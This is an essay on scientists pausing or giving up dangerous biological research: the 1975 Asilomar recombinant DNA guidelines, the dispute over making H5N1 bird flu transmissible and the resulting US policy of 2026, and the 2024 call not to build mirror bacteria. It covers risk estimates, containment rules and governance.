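The participants disagreed about the size of the risk and about who was competent to judge it. A working group on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson wanted the moratorium to end without such categories of restriction, and Singer demanded that he explain what had changed since he signed the letter. The group on animal viruses thought the existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough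 for most experiments. Only Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented from its report, because he wanted no animal virus DNA cloned until safer carriers were available. A day later the whole group endorsed a version that recommended biological as well as physical barriers.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier by promoting the idea of disabling the bacteria and plasmids so that they would die outside the laboratory. An escape would then matter much less. On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen to a scientist whose experiment injured someone. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

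The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
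| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes, or cloning frog DNA | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safer ones as they become available |
| Moderate | Cloning animal virus genes or random pieces of mammal DNA | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept below that outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Strains that tests show cannot spread |

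Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues called the risk estimates "difficult and intuitive", and expected to raise or lower them as knowledge improved.

The seven-month pause produced little data about the hazards, because it forbade many of the experiments that could show whether the fears were justified. It mainly gave a scattered group of researchers time to agree on rules and to come up with the idea of using disabled bacteria. The rules then allowed those experiments to go ahead under containment.

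The new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of disabled bacteria and carriers. The guidelines bound laboratories that received NIH money, but not private companies.

The public argument grew worse. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, the city council halted the work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules much like those of the NIH, and the city made them law. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills. Berg, who had started the public warning, travelled the country opposing legislation and told a senator that the whole exercise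 had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The Cambridge board's recommendations are some evidence that he feared the public more than he needed to, since non-scientists who had time to study the question reached nearly the same answer as the scientists.

### Evidence that lowered the concern

Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories since. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had fed K-12 to people and found that it survived poorly in the gut and was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria. They presented this evidence at Asilomar, but the participants had little time to absorb it.

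In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. A gut bacterium needs several abilities to do so, such as clinging to the gut wall, resisting the body's defences and passing from person to person. K-12 had lost too many of these for one inserted gene to restore them. The meeting's chairman reported unanimous agreement that nobody could turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by inserting DNA. Some participants objected afterwards that they had not agreed about a second danger, that K-12 might pass a harmful plasmid to a hardier wild strain.

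An NIH team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the original fear about tumour viruses more directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but is not known to infect people. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into a disabled form of K-12. The moratorium would have forbidden this Type 2 experiment. The researchers fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies.

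None of the mice that received these bacteria became infected. The viral DNA was still intact, because it infected mice once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid. In a second set of tests, they used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier. When it held two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, a complete copy could separate from the carrier, and some injected mice became infected. Mice that swallowed the material did not, and it was far less infectious than polyoma itself. Putting the virus's genes into bacteria had made the genes less dangerous, at least when swallowed, which was the route people feared most.

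A column in Grist reports the historian Susan Wright's charge that the scientists who designed the risk tests were thinking about public opinion. In a transcript, one of them admits that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". In September 1979 *Science* published the team's hamster tests, in which some forms of the hybrid DNA caused tumours when injected, so the column is wrong to claim that no major journal published disturbing results about tumours in test animals. Wright's complaint about the choice of bacteria is more convincing, because tests on disabled K-12 could support looser rules for K-12 but gave little evidence about hardier bacteria.

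Experience also reassured people, though it was weaker evidence than it seemed. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, unpublished, pointing out that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. If each study had carried a 1% chance of visible harm, there would have been about an 8% chance (0.99^250) of seeing none in 250 studies. The clean record was evidence against a risk that large, but it could not rule out a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, or cancers that take decades to appear. The experiments on mice and the reasons to think that K-12 could not spread mattered more.

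In December 1978, before the first polyoma papers appeared, the NIH loosened its restrictions on work with K-12. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of containment. In February 1982 the advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines non-mandatory, so Distillations is wrong to say that this happened in 1981. The version issued that April still bound laboratories with NIH funding, but it replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review of the riskiest work, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

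### Was the pause a mistake?

Watson later called himself a "jackass" for signing the 1974 letter and described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response". In 1977 he compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. In a Web of Stories interview, he said of the time before the moratorium that "we wanted to seem like good guys". He was right that the danger was small, but nobody had the evidence to show it in 1974. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge should ignore both the absence of accidents since 1975 and the benefits of the technique, because nobody at Asilomar could have known about either. On that basis the moratorium looks reasonable, because it delayed two kinds of experiment for seven months when the possible harm included a contagious cancer. Watson's complaint is stronger against the years of costly containment and political conflict that followed.

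Berg was less sure in 1977 than he later became. When a television interviewer asked him that March whether he had regrets, he said it had been right at that time and place, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had it to do over again. By 2004 he was arguing that scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that this had helped prevent restrictive national laws. None of the bills in Congress passed, but the scientists' warning had provoked many of them, so it is hard to know whether silence would have led to less regulation or more.

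The critics objected to who had made the decisions. During the meeting, members of the activist group Science for the People, including molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that the profession was not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but they did not invite him.

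Berg answers that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, while the participants had to decide at once whether their experiments were safe. That is a fair defence for those subjects but a less convincing one for weapons, since the Type 1 experiments would have shown how to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, which a weapons designer might want. An international treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, which may have made the subject look settled. The Soviet Union had signed it while secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering in such weapons. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped that programme, but it might have warned governments that the treaty did not provide for inspections.

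Most of the participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium that both inventors had called for. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims to the invention, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it a month before Asilomar. According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Cohen said that he would gain nothing personally, and later argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow the NIH rules. The patent did not violate the moratorium, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that the field could regulate itself impartially.

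### Why it worked then

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and many of them got the enzyme EcoRI from Boyer's laboratory, so a letter from the leading researchers reached almost everyone involved. Nearly all of them depended on public money, which let the NIH turn a voluntary agreement into a condition of its grants. The main fears were also specific enough to test, unlike the question of whether anyone should alter human genes, so cautious and impatient scientists could agree that results should decide when to relax the rules.

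At first there was also little commercial rivalry, but that changed quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs with cloned genes, and several groups raced to clone the insulin gene. In 1977 a researcher on the insulin project at Boyer's university used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The guidelines had appeared only a year earlier and covered his laboratory, but he had confused "approved" with "certified". Nobody was harmed. The breach came to light through a rumour.

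Berg doubted in 2004 that another such meeting would succeed, because economic interests and ethical conflicts now divided people before they could agree on the facts. Biologists have nevertheless tried further pauses, on altered bird flu and on mirror-image bacteria. In February 2025, some 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary to discuss biotechnology and its newer risks, including those from AI. They issued no joint statement, as the French watchdog Inf'OGM noted. They published 27 appeals, which they called entreaties. An appeal needed support from only 10% of attendees, according to *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025).

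## The dispute over making bird flu transmissible, 2011 to 2026

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed about 60% of the several hundred people with confirmed infections. Most had caught it from poultry, and it had never spread easily from person to person. Ferrets catch and pass on flu much as people do, so Fouchier's result suggested that a laboratory now held a virus that could start a pandemic. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had similar findings, although Doherty and Thomas (2012) noted in *Dangerous for ferrets* that the group had started from a modified virus that was probably less harmful.

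Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic. It had been infecting people since 1997 without doing so, and some flu experts doubted that it could. If a few mutations were enough, identifying them would let health agencies watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics feared that the modified virus might escape, or that somebody might use the published papers to recreate it.

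### The biosecurity board's reversal

Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The American government, which had helped fund both groups, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

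This advice required a way to give the details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee had done this with uranium papers by sending them to a small circle of American researchers. But flu researchers worked in dozens of countries, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard for American officials to share a paper with some foreigners while keeping it from everyone else. In February 2012 participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

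On 30 March the board changed its advice after reading revised versions. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not directly help anyone do harm, that knowing the mutations might help surveillance, and that nobody had found a workable way to restrict the details. In his new version, Fouchier also clarified that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died. The minority still thought his paper too useful to a potential attacker. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence.

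### The researchers' own pause

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures, and to let governments review their rules. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 had asked for the hazards to be evaluated before anyone resumed, whereas the flu researchers already believed their work was safe enough and named no finding that would make them give it up.

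Governments used some of the time to tighten oversight. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that scientists seeking U.S. funding for certain experiments on H5N1 and 14 other agents now faced extra requirements. The field also kept growing. In 2013, 22 virologists announced their interest in similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu, according to *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014).

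### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that its staff had moved live anthrax bacteria out of a secure laboratory, thinking they were dead, and may have exposed dozens of workers. In July the agency disclosed that it had sent out a sample of mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and that other government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. A mix-up with Ebola samples followed in December.

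Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more transmissible. But the accidents weakened the argument that such work was safe in the best laboratories, because filters and airtight cabinets cannot contain a microbe that a worker carries out of the building by mistake.

Two groups of scientists issued rival statements that July. The Cambridge Working Group, which included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, warned that accidents with newly created pathogens "raise grave new concerns" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen*). It wanted researchers to curtail the experiments until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, whose signers included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely under the existing rules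 and needed to do so to understand disease. It added that research results are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes it hard to weigh risks against benefits accurately. This difficulty led the critics and the researchers to opposite conclusions about whether the work should wait for such an assessment.

In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It also asked researchers to pause work that already had funding. The order covered part of gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. It affected 18 of the NIH's more than 250 active projects on these viruses.

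### Two estimates of the risk

That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In simulations, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in a given year.

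Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill 1% to 60% of those it infected. They estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, though the actual number would be zero in almost every year. (They put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a slip, since their own inputs give about 17 million and only that figure leads to an average near 2,000.) One NIH institute had recorded about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work, which raised the average to between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

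A month later, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He started from the same American accident records but noted that none of the four infections involved a virus. He then divided the risk by a series of factors to account for his laboratory's safeguards.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
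|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, from the records | 0.2% | Under 0.014%, for ten workers | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | No adjustment | Divided by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | Divided by about 3 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Divided by 5 | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before safeguards | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | None |
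| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | No adjustment | Divided by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divided by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divided by 2 | 2 times |
| Chance of an escape that spreads, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

Fouchier also thought a death rate of 60% was unrealistic, because doctors rarely test people with mild infections. He gave no death toll of his own. The death rate alone accounts for a factor of 60 within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but it explains none of the gap in the table. Even if an escape caused the worst pandemic they considered, Fouchier's highest probability would give an average of only about 0.04 deaths per laboratory-year.

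### Why the safeguards do not simply multiply

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, challenged nearly every factor in Fouchier's calculation. If no accidents occur in a given number of years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. No viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. They said the factors of 10 for equipment and 100 for quarantine were guesses without data. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times. They also pointed out that many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier was counting some of that protection twice.

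Their most important objection was that several safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier credited them with dividing the risk by 5 and by 100, or by 500 together. But if staff miss one exposure in a hundred, the two measures together can divide the risk by at most 100, even if they work perfectly in every other case. If staff miss one in ten, the limit is 10. In most laboratory infections nobody can identify the cause, which suggests that workers often miss the exposure. None of the measures helps much if a live sample leaves the building under the wrong label, as happened at the CDC.

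A figure as low as one in 33 billion is also implausible because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. A one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier's argument is mistaken and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is correct would by itself contribute a risk of one in 10 billion per year, more than three times his highest figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. Its upper end assumes the worst value for every input, and they acknowledged that better containment, or a virus that spread poorly in people, would lower the risk. But even their lowest estimate, divided by 100, leaves an average of about 20 deaths per laboratory-year, a risk few other experiments carry. Fouchier's comparison with natural pandemics is fairer to his side. Flu pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years, and even at his critics' highest figure, it would take about 30 laboratories to double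 that rate.

More data did not settle the argument, because the most important inputs to a risk estimate were almost impossible to measure. Accidents are so rare that even thousands of laboratory-years of data are little help in estimating the risk at a particular laboratory, and many accidents go unreported. Nobody can ethically test whether an altered virus spreads between people. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the government hired to assess the risks during the funding pause, concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to estimate how often accidents would lead to infections. Its assessment was mostly limited to comparing one kind of experiment with another.

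The ferret results did not settle how deadly Fouchier's virus was. None of the six ferrets that caught it through the air died, but with so few animals the true death rate could have been as high as 46%. All six ferrets that received it directly into their airways died. In 2011 Fouchier had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and Michael Imperiale, a member of the biosecurity board, said that the first manuscript had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Fouchier may have been honestly correcting the record when he later emphasized that the virus was mild, but he had a strong interest at the time in making the work look safe. His critics also had a settled opinion, since they called for an impartial assessment while stating that the balance of risks and benefits was already "evidently unfavorable" for experiments that made bird flu more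 transmissible.

### The value of the experiments

The researchers had some evidence that the work was useful. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had linked to transmission. They also used such mutations to judge the threat from H7N9. In principle, the same information could help officials choose which strains to make vaccines against before a pandemic. The experiments also showed that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals, which nobody could have proved without making such a virus.

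Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether the strains the CDC had picked out were really more dangerous than others. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, and Fouchier's own laboratory had found that adding it made no detectable difference. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu virus before its pandemic began. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before 2011, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the experiments had influenced these preparations. They also argued that the money could pay for safer research, which might also bring unexpected benefits.

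They then argued that Fouchier's defence also weakened the case for his experiments. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually mild in people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they are also a worse guide to which wild viruses to fear. If only a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter, and three out of four warnings based on them are false. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a warning that is right one time in four could still be very valuable if only one wild strain in a thousand is dangerous. The warnings are useful only if the strains they pick out are more dangerous than average, and no one had shown that they were.

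Later evidence made it harder to defend the work as both useful and harmless. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015), Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues compared 240 estimates of how flu spreads. Transmission in ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how readily flu subtypes spread among people. Ferrets are therefore a fair guide to human transmission, so the experiments are more informative, but an escape would also be more dangerous.

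### From case review to a ban

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the American health department began to review such projects one by one before paying for them. Two members of a working group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. In 2018 the department approved new flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose work the pause had delayed for several years, but it did not publish its reviews.

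The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American money had supported work on bat viruses. In May 2024 the White House announced rules that would send more experiments to special review, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. In an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were to take effect, President Trump replaced this approach and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research until they had a stricter policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

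Some of those fears proved justified. About half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is a poor fit for a rule about sudden pandemics.

The United States Government (2026) issued the promised policy in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

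- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it spread or survive
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An independent body must review experiments that only might have such results and be satisfied that the ban does not cover them. The ban would almost certainly cover Fouchier's and Kawaoka's original experiments.

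The policy also covers researchers who discover a danger during their work. If a project may have crossed the policy's threshold for dangerous research, its leader must stop the work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose federal funding for up to five years. This gives scientists a strong reason to report dangers, but it may also lead them to avoid whole subjects where they might find one.

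It is still unclear how strict the ban will be. The policy's opening describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but under a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and one of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

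The ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, or work that other governments pay for. Fouchier's laboratory, for example, has also received European Union funding. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 will stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

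## Biologists who gave up building mirror life, 2019 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody build mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. Several of the scientists had once hoped to build such bacteria themselves. They gave up that goal at least ten years before anyone was likely to reach it, whereas the bird flu researchers were defending viruses they had already made.

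### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality. A molecule often does not fit a receptor shaped for its mirror image. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse give the example of thalidomide, a drug that its maker sold as a mixture of both forms. One form was a mild sedative, and the other caused severe birth defects.

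All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some proteins and of short stretches of DNA. Natural enzymes cannot easily break these down, so drugs made from them might last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions. A mirror bacterium would contain the reversed form of every molecule that has a handedness. It could not evolve from a natural bacterium, because a cell with only some of its molecules reversed would sicken or die.

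Biologists hoped to use mirror bacteria to make such drugs and to learn how life began. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zadeh that anyone who could make a mirror cell could make anything, because they would understand every step that life requires.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous for the same reason that mirror drugs are attractive. Immune cells detect bacteria with sensors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. The body also has to cut up a bacterium's proteins before it can make most kinds of antibody, and mirror proteins resist cutting. Mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, although they did respond to the normal versions. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and amoebae might be unable to digest one.

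Even slow-growing mirror bacteria might spread if they multiplied faster than they died. McCarty and Moorhouse calculated that a population starting from a single cell and growing by 10% a day could outnumber all the bacteria on Earth in about two years if it never ran short of food. But mirror bacteria could not eat much of what natural bacteria eat. They would depend mainly on nutrients that have no handedness, and scientists disagree about whether these would be enough.

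### How the biologists changed their minds

In 1992, after chemists in California made a mirror-image enzyme, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University replied with a warning that escaped mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack by normal life. They advised anyone thinking of making it to consider this first. The idea seemed too remote for biologists to take seriously.

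In February 2019 the National Science Foundation, an American public funder, brought about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to Virginia to suggest exciting research. Ornes reports that mirror bacteria became a favourite (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026). John Glass, who builds artificial cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool. Later that year the foundation gave a team that included Adamala a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". McCarty and Moorhouse put the grant at $3 million, and Zadeh at around $4 million.

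The word "safely" shows that the team had given safety some thought, but nobody at the Virginia meeting had the expertise to ask how a body would respond to a mirror infection. "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room," Glass said. He also said the chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building artificial cells, and the biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. The difficult questions about risk came from outside the team, as they had with the gene-splicing experiment that Paul Berg put off in 1971.

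Concerns about mirror life came partly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American foundation that had collected information on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study such risks, including mirror life. Esvelt had already urged caution about his own invention, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Ornes writes that someone at the foundation suggested looking into mirror life, while Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Esvelt took his worries to the foundation.

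Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt explained his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none and then asked leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists, also hoping for reassurance. The question was new to all of them. He and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak brought together a larger group, which included Adamala and others who had been working towards mirror cells. From late 2023 the group treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to disprove it. The microbiologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer that they had all done their best and had failed.

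Several members described how they changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then looked at the earlier steps of the immune response and realised that the body might never detect a mirror organism, and so never start making antibodies. Early in 2024, Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass and went through the arguments on both sides with him. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass said, because he saw that twenty years of his own work might be leading to a catastrophe. Adamala told Zadeh that her change of mind "was very gradual", and told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first.

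This was a demanding test in one respect, because people who had planned their research around mirror cells had strong reasons to want the hypothesis to fail. But no mirror bacterium existed to experiment on, so the group could only study what scientists already knew about immune systems and microbes. The later list of signatures does not measure opinion in the field, since anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

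Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency and the governments of Britain and Singapore, among others. On 12 December 2024 they released a 299-page technical report and a short article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Its 38 authors wrote that most of them had been "initially skeptical" of any major risk, but that they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

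These scientists chose to publicise the danger, even though a long report on the feasibility of mirror life might interest someone who would misuse it. Leo Szilard, by contrast, had tried in 1939 to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) support the choice of publicity in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They argue that secrecy is impossible when the materials and skills exist around the world, and that trying to keep it would make governments suspicious of one another.

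Adamala and her colleagues on the mirror-cell project abandoned it. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she told Zimmer. They gave up a real ambition, but they lost less than they would have a decade later. They had no finished discovery to suppress, no company depended on the work, and the *Science* article left biologists free to keep building artificial cells of the normal handedness.

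### The burden of proof

Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody create a mirror organism unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating one and funders not to pay for it. Under their proposal, anyone who wants to build a mirror organism must first show that it is safe, whereas in most fields scientists may do an experiment unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous.

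The rule reverses the burden of proof only near the end of the path from molecule to organism.

| Work | Advice of Adamala and colleagues in 2024 | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for medicine or research | No new restrictions | Anyone who wants to limit it |
| Artificial cells of normal handedness | Most of this work should continue | Anyone who wants to limit it |
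| A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins | Not mentioned | Disputed |
| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it | Anyone who wants to make one |
| A mirror organism, even a deliberately weakened one | Do not create it | Anyone who wants to create one |

In the last row, Adamala and colleagues reject the solution that had made agreement easier at Asilomar in 1975, when biologists accepted gene splicing in bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They argue that a weakened mirror bacterium might evolve to survive outside the laboratory or escape through human error. Even if it did neither, its existence would make it much easier for someone else to make a version without the safeguards.

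Regulators already put the burden of proof on the maker in some industries. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo contrasted drugs with food. A company needs approval before it sells a new drug, but it can sell most foods without approval, and regulators act only if a problem appears.

A drug company can meet its burden of proof by testing the drug, but nobody may make a mirror bacterium to test it. Evidence of safety would have to come from less dangerous experiments, such as exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues encourage. Reassuring results might not be enough, because they would have to hold for every kind of bacterium that somebody might copy in mirror form. Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is which bacterium would be the worst, not whether mirror life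 is dangerous.

The article also does not define "compelling". Charo, who helped to lead the debate on editing human genes, said that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is a prohibition in disguise. Her criticism applies to this rule, which is in practice an indefinite ban, though its authors say they would reconsider it.

An indefinite ban may still be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that mirror bacteria would save a million lives through better medicines if they were safe, and would kill a billion people if the fears were correct. Building them would be a bad bet if the fears had more than about a one in a thousand chance of being correct. The true benefit may be much smaller, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, and a smaller benefit would lower that threshold. Waiting is also very valuable, because creating the organism would be irreversible and scientists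 can learn about the danger without creating it.

A careless critic could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything, because anyone can imagine a billion deaths. The reasoning is stronger for mirror life because the feared harm follows from known features of immune systems, and because specialists in each relevant field looked for a flaw and did not find one.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria could thrive. He told Scientific American, in the article *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". They would find little to eat in a world of the opposite handedness, and would have to compete for that food with organisms that had adapted to that world over billions of years. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur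 in both left- and right-handed forms, even on disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system can recognise both.

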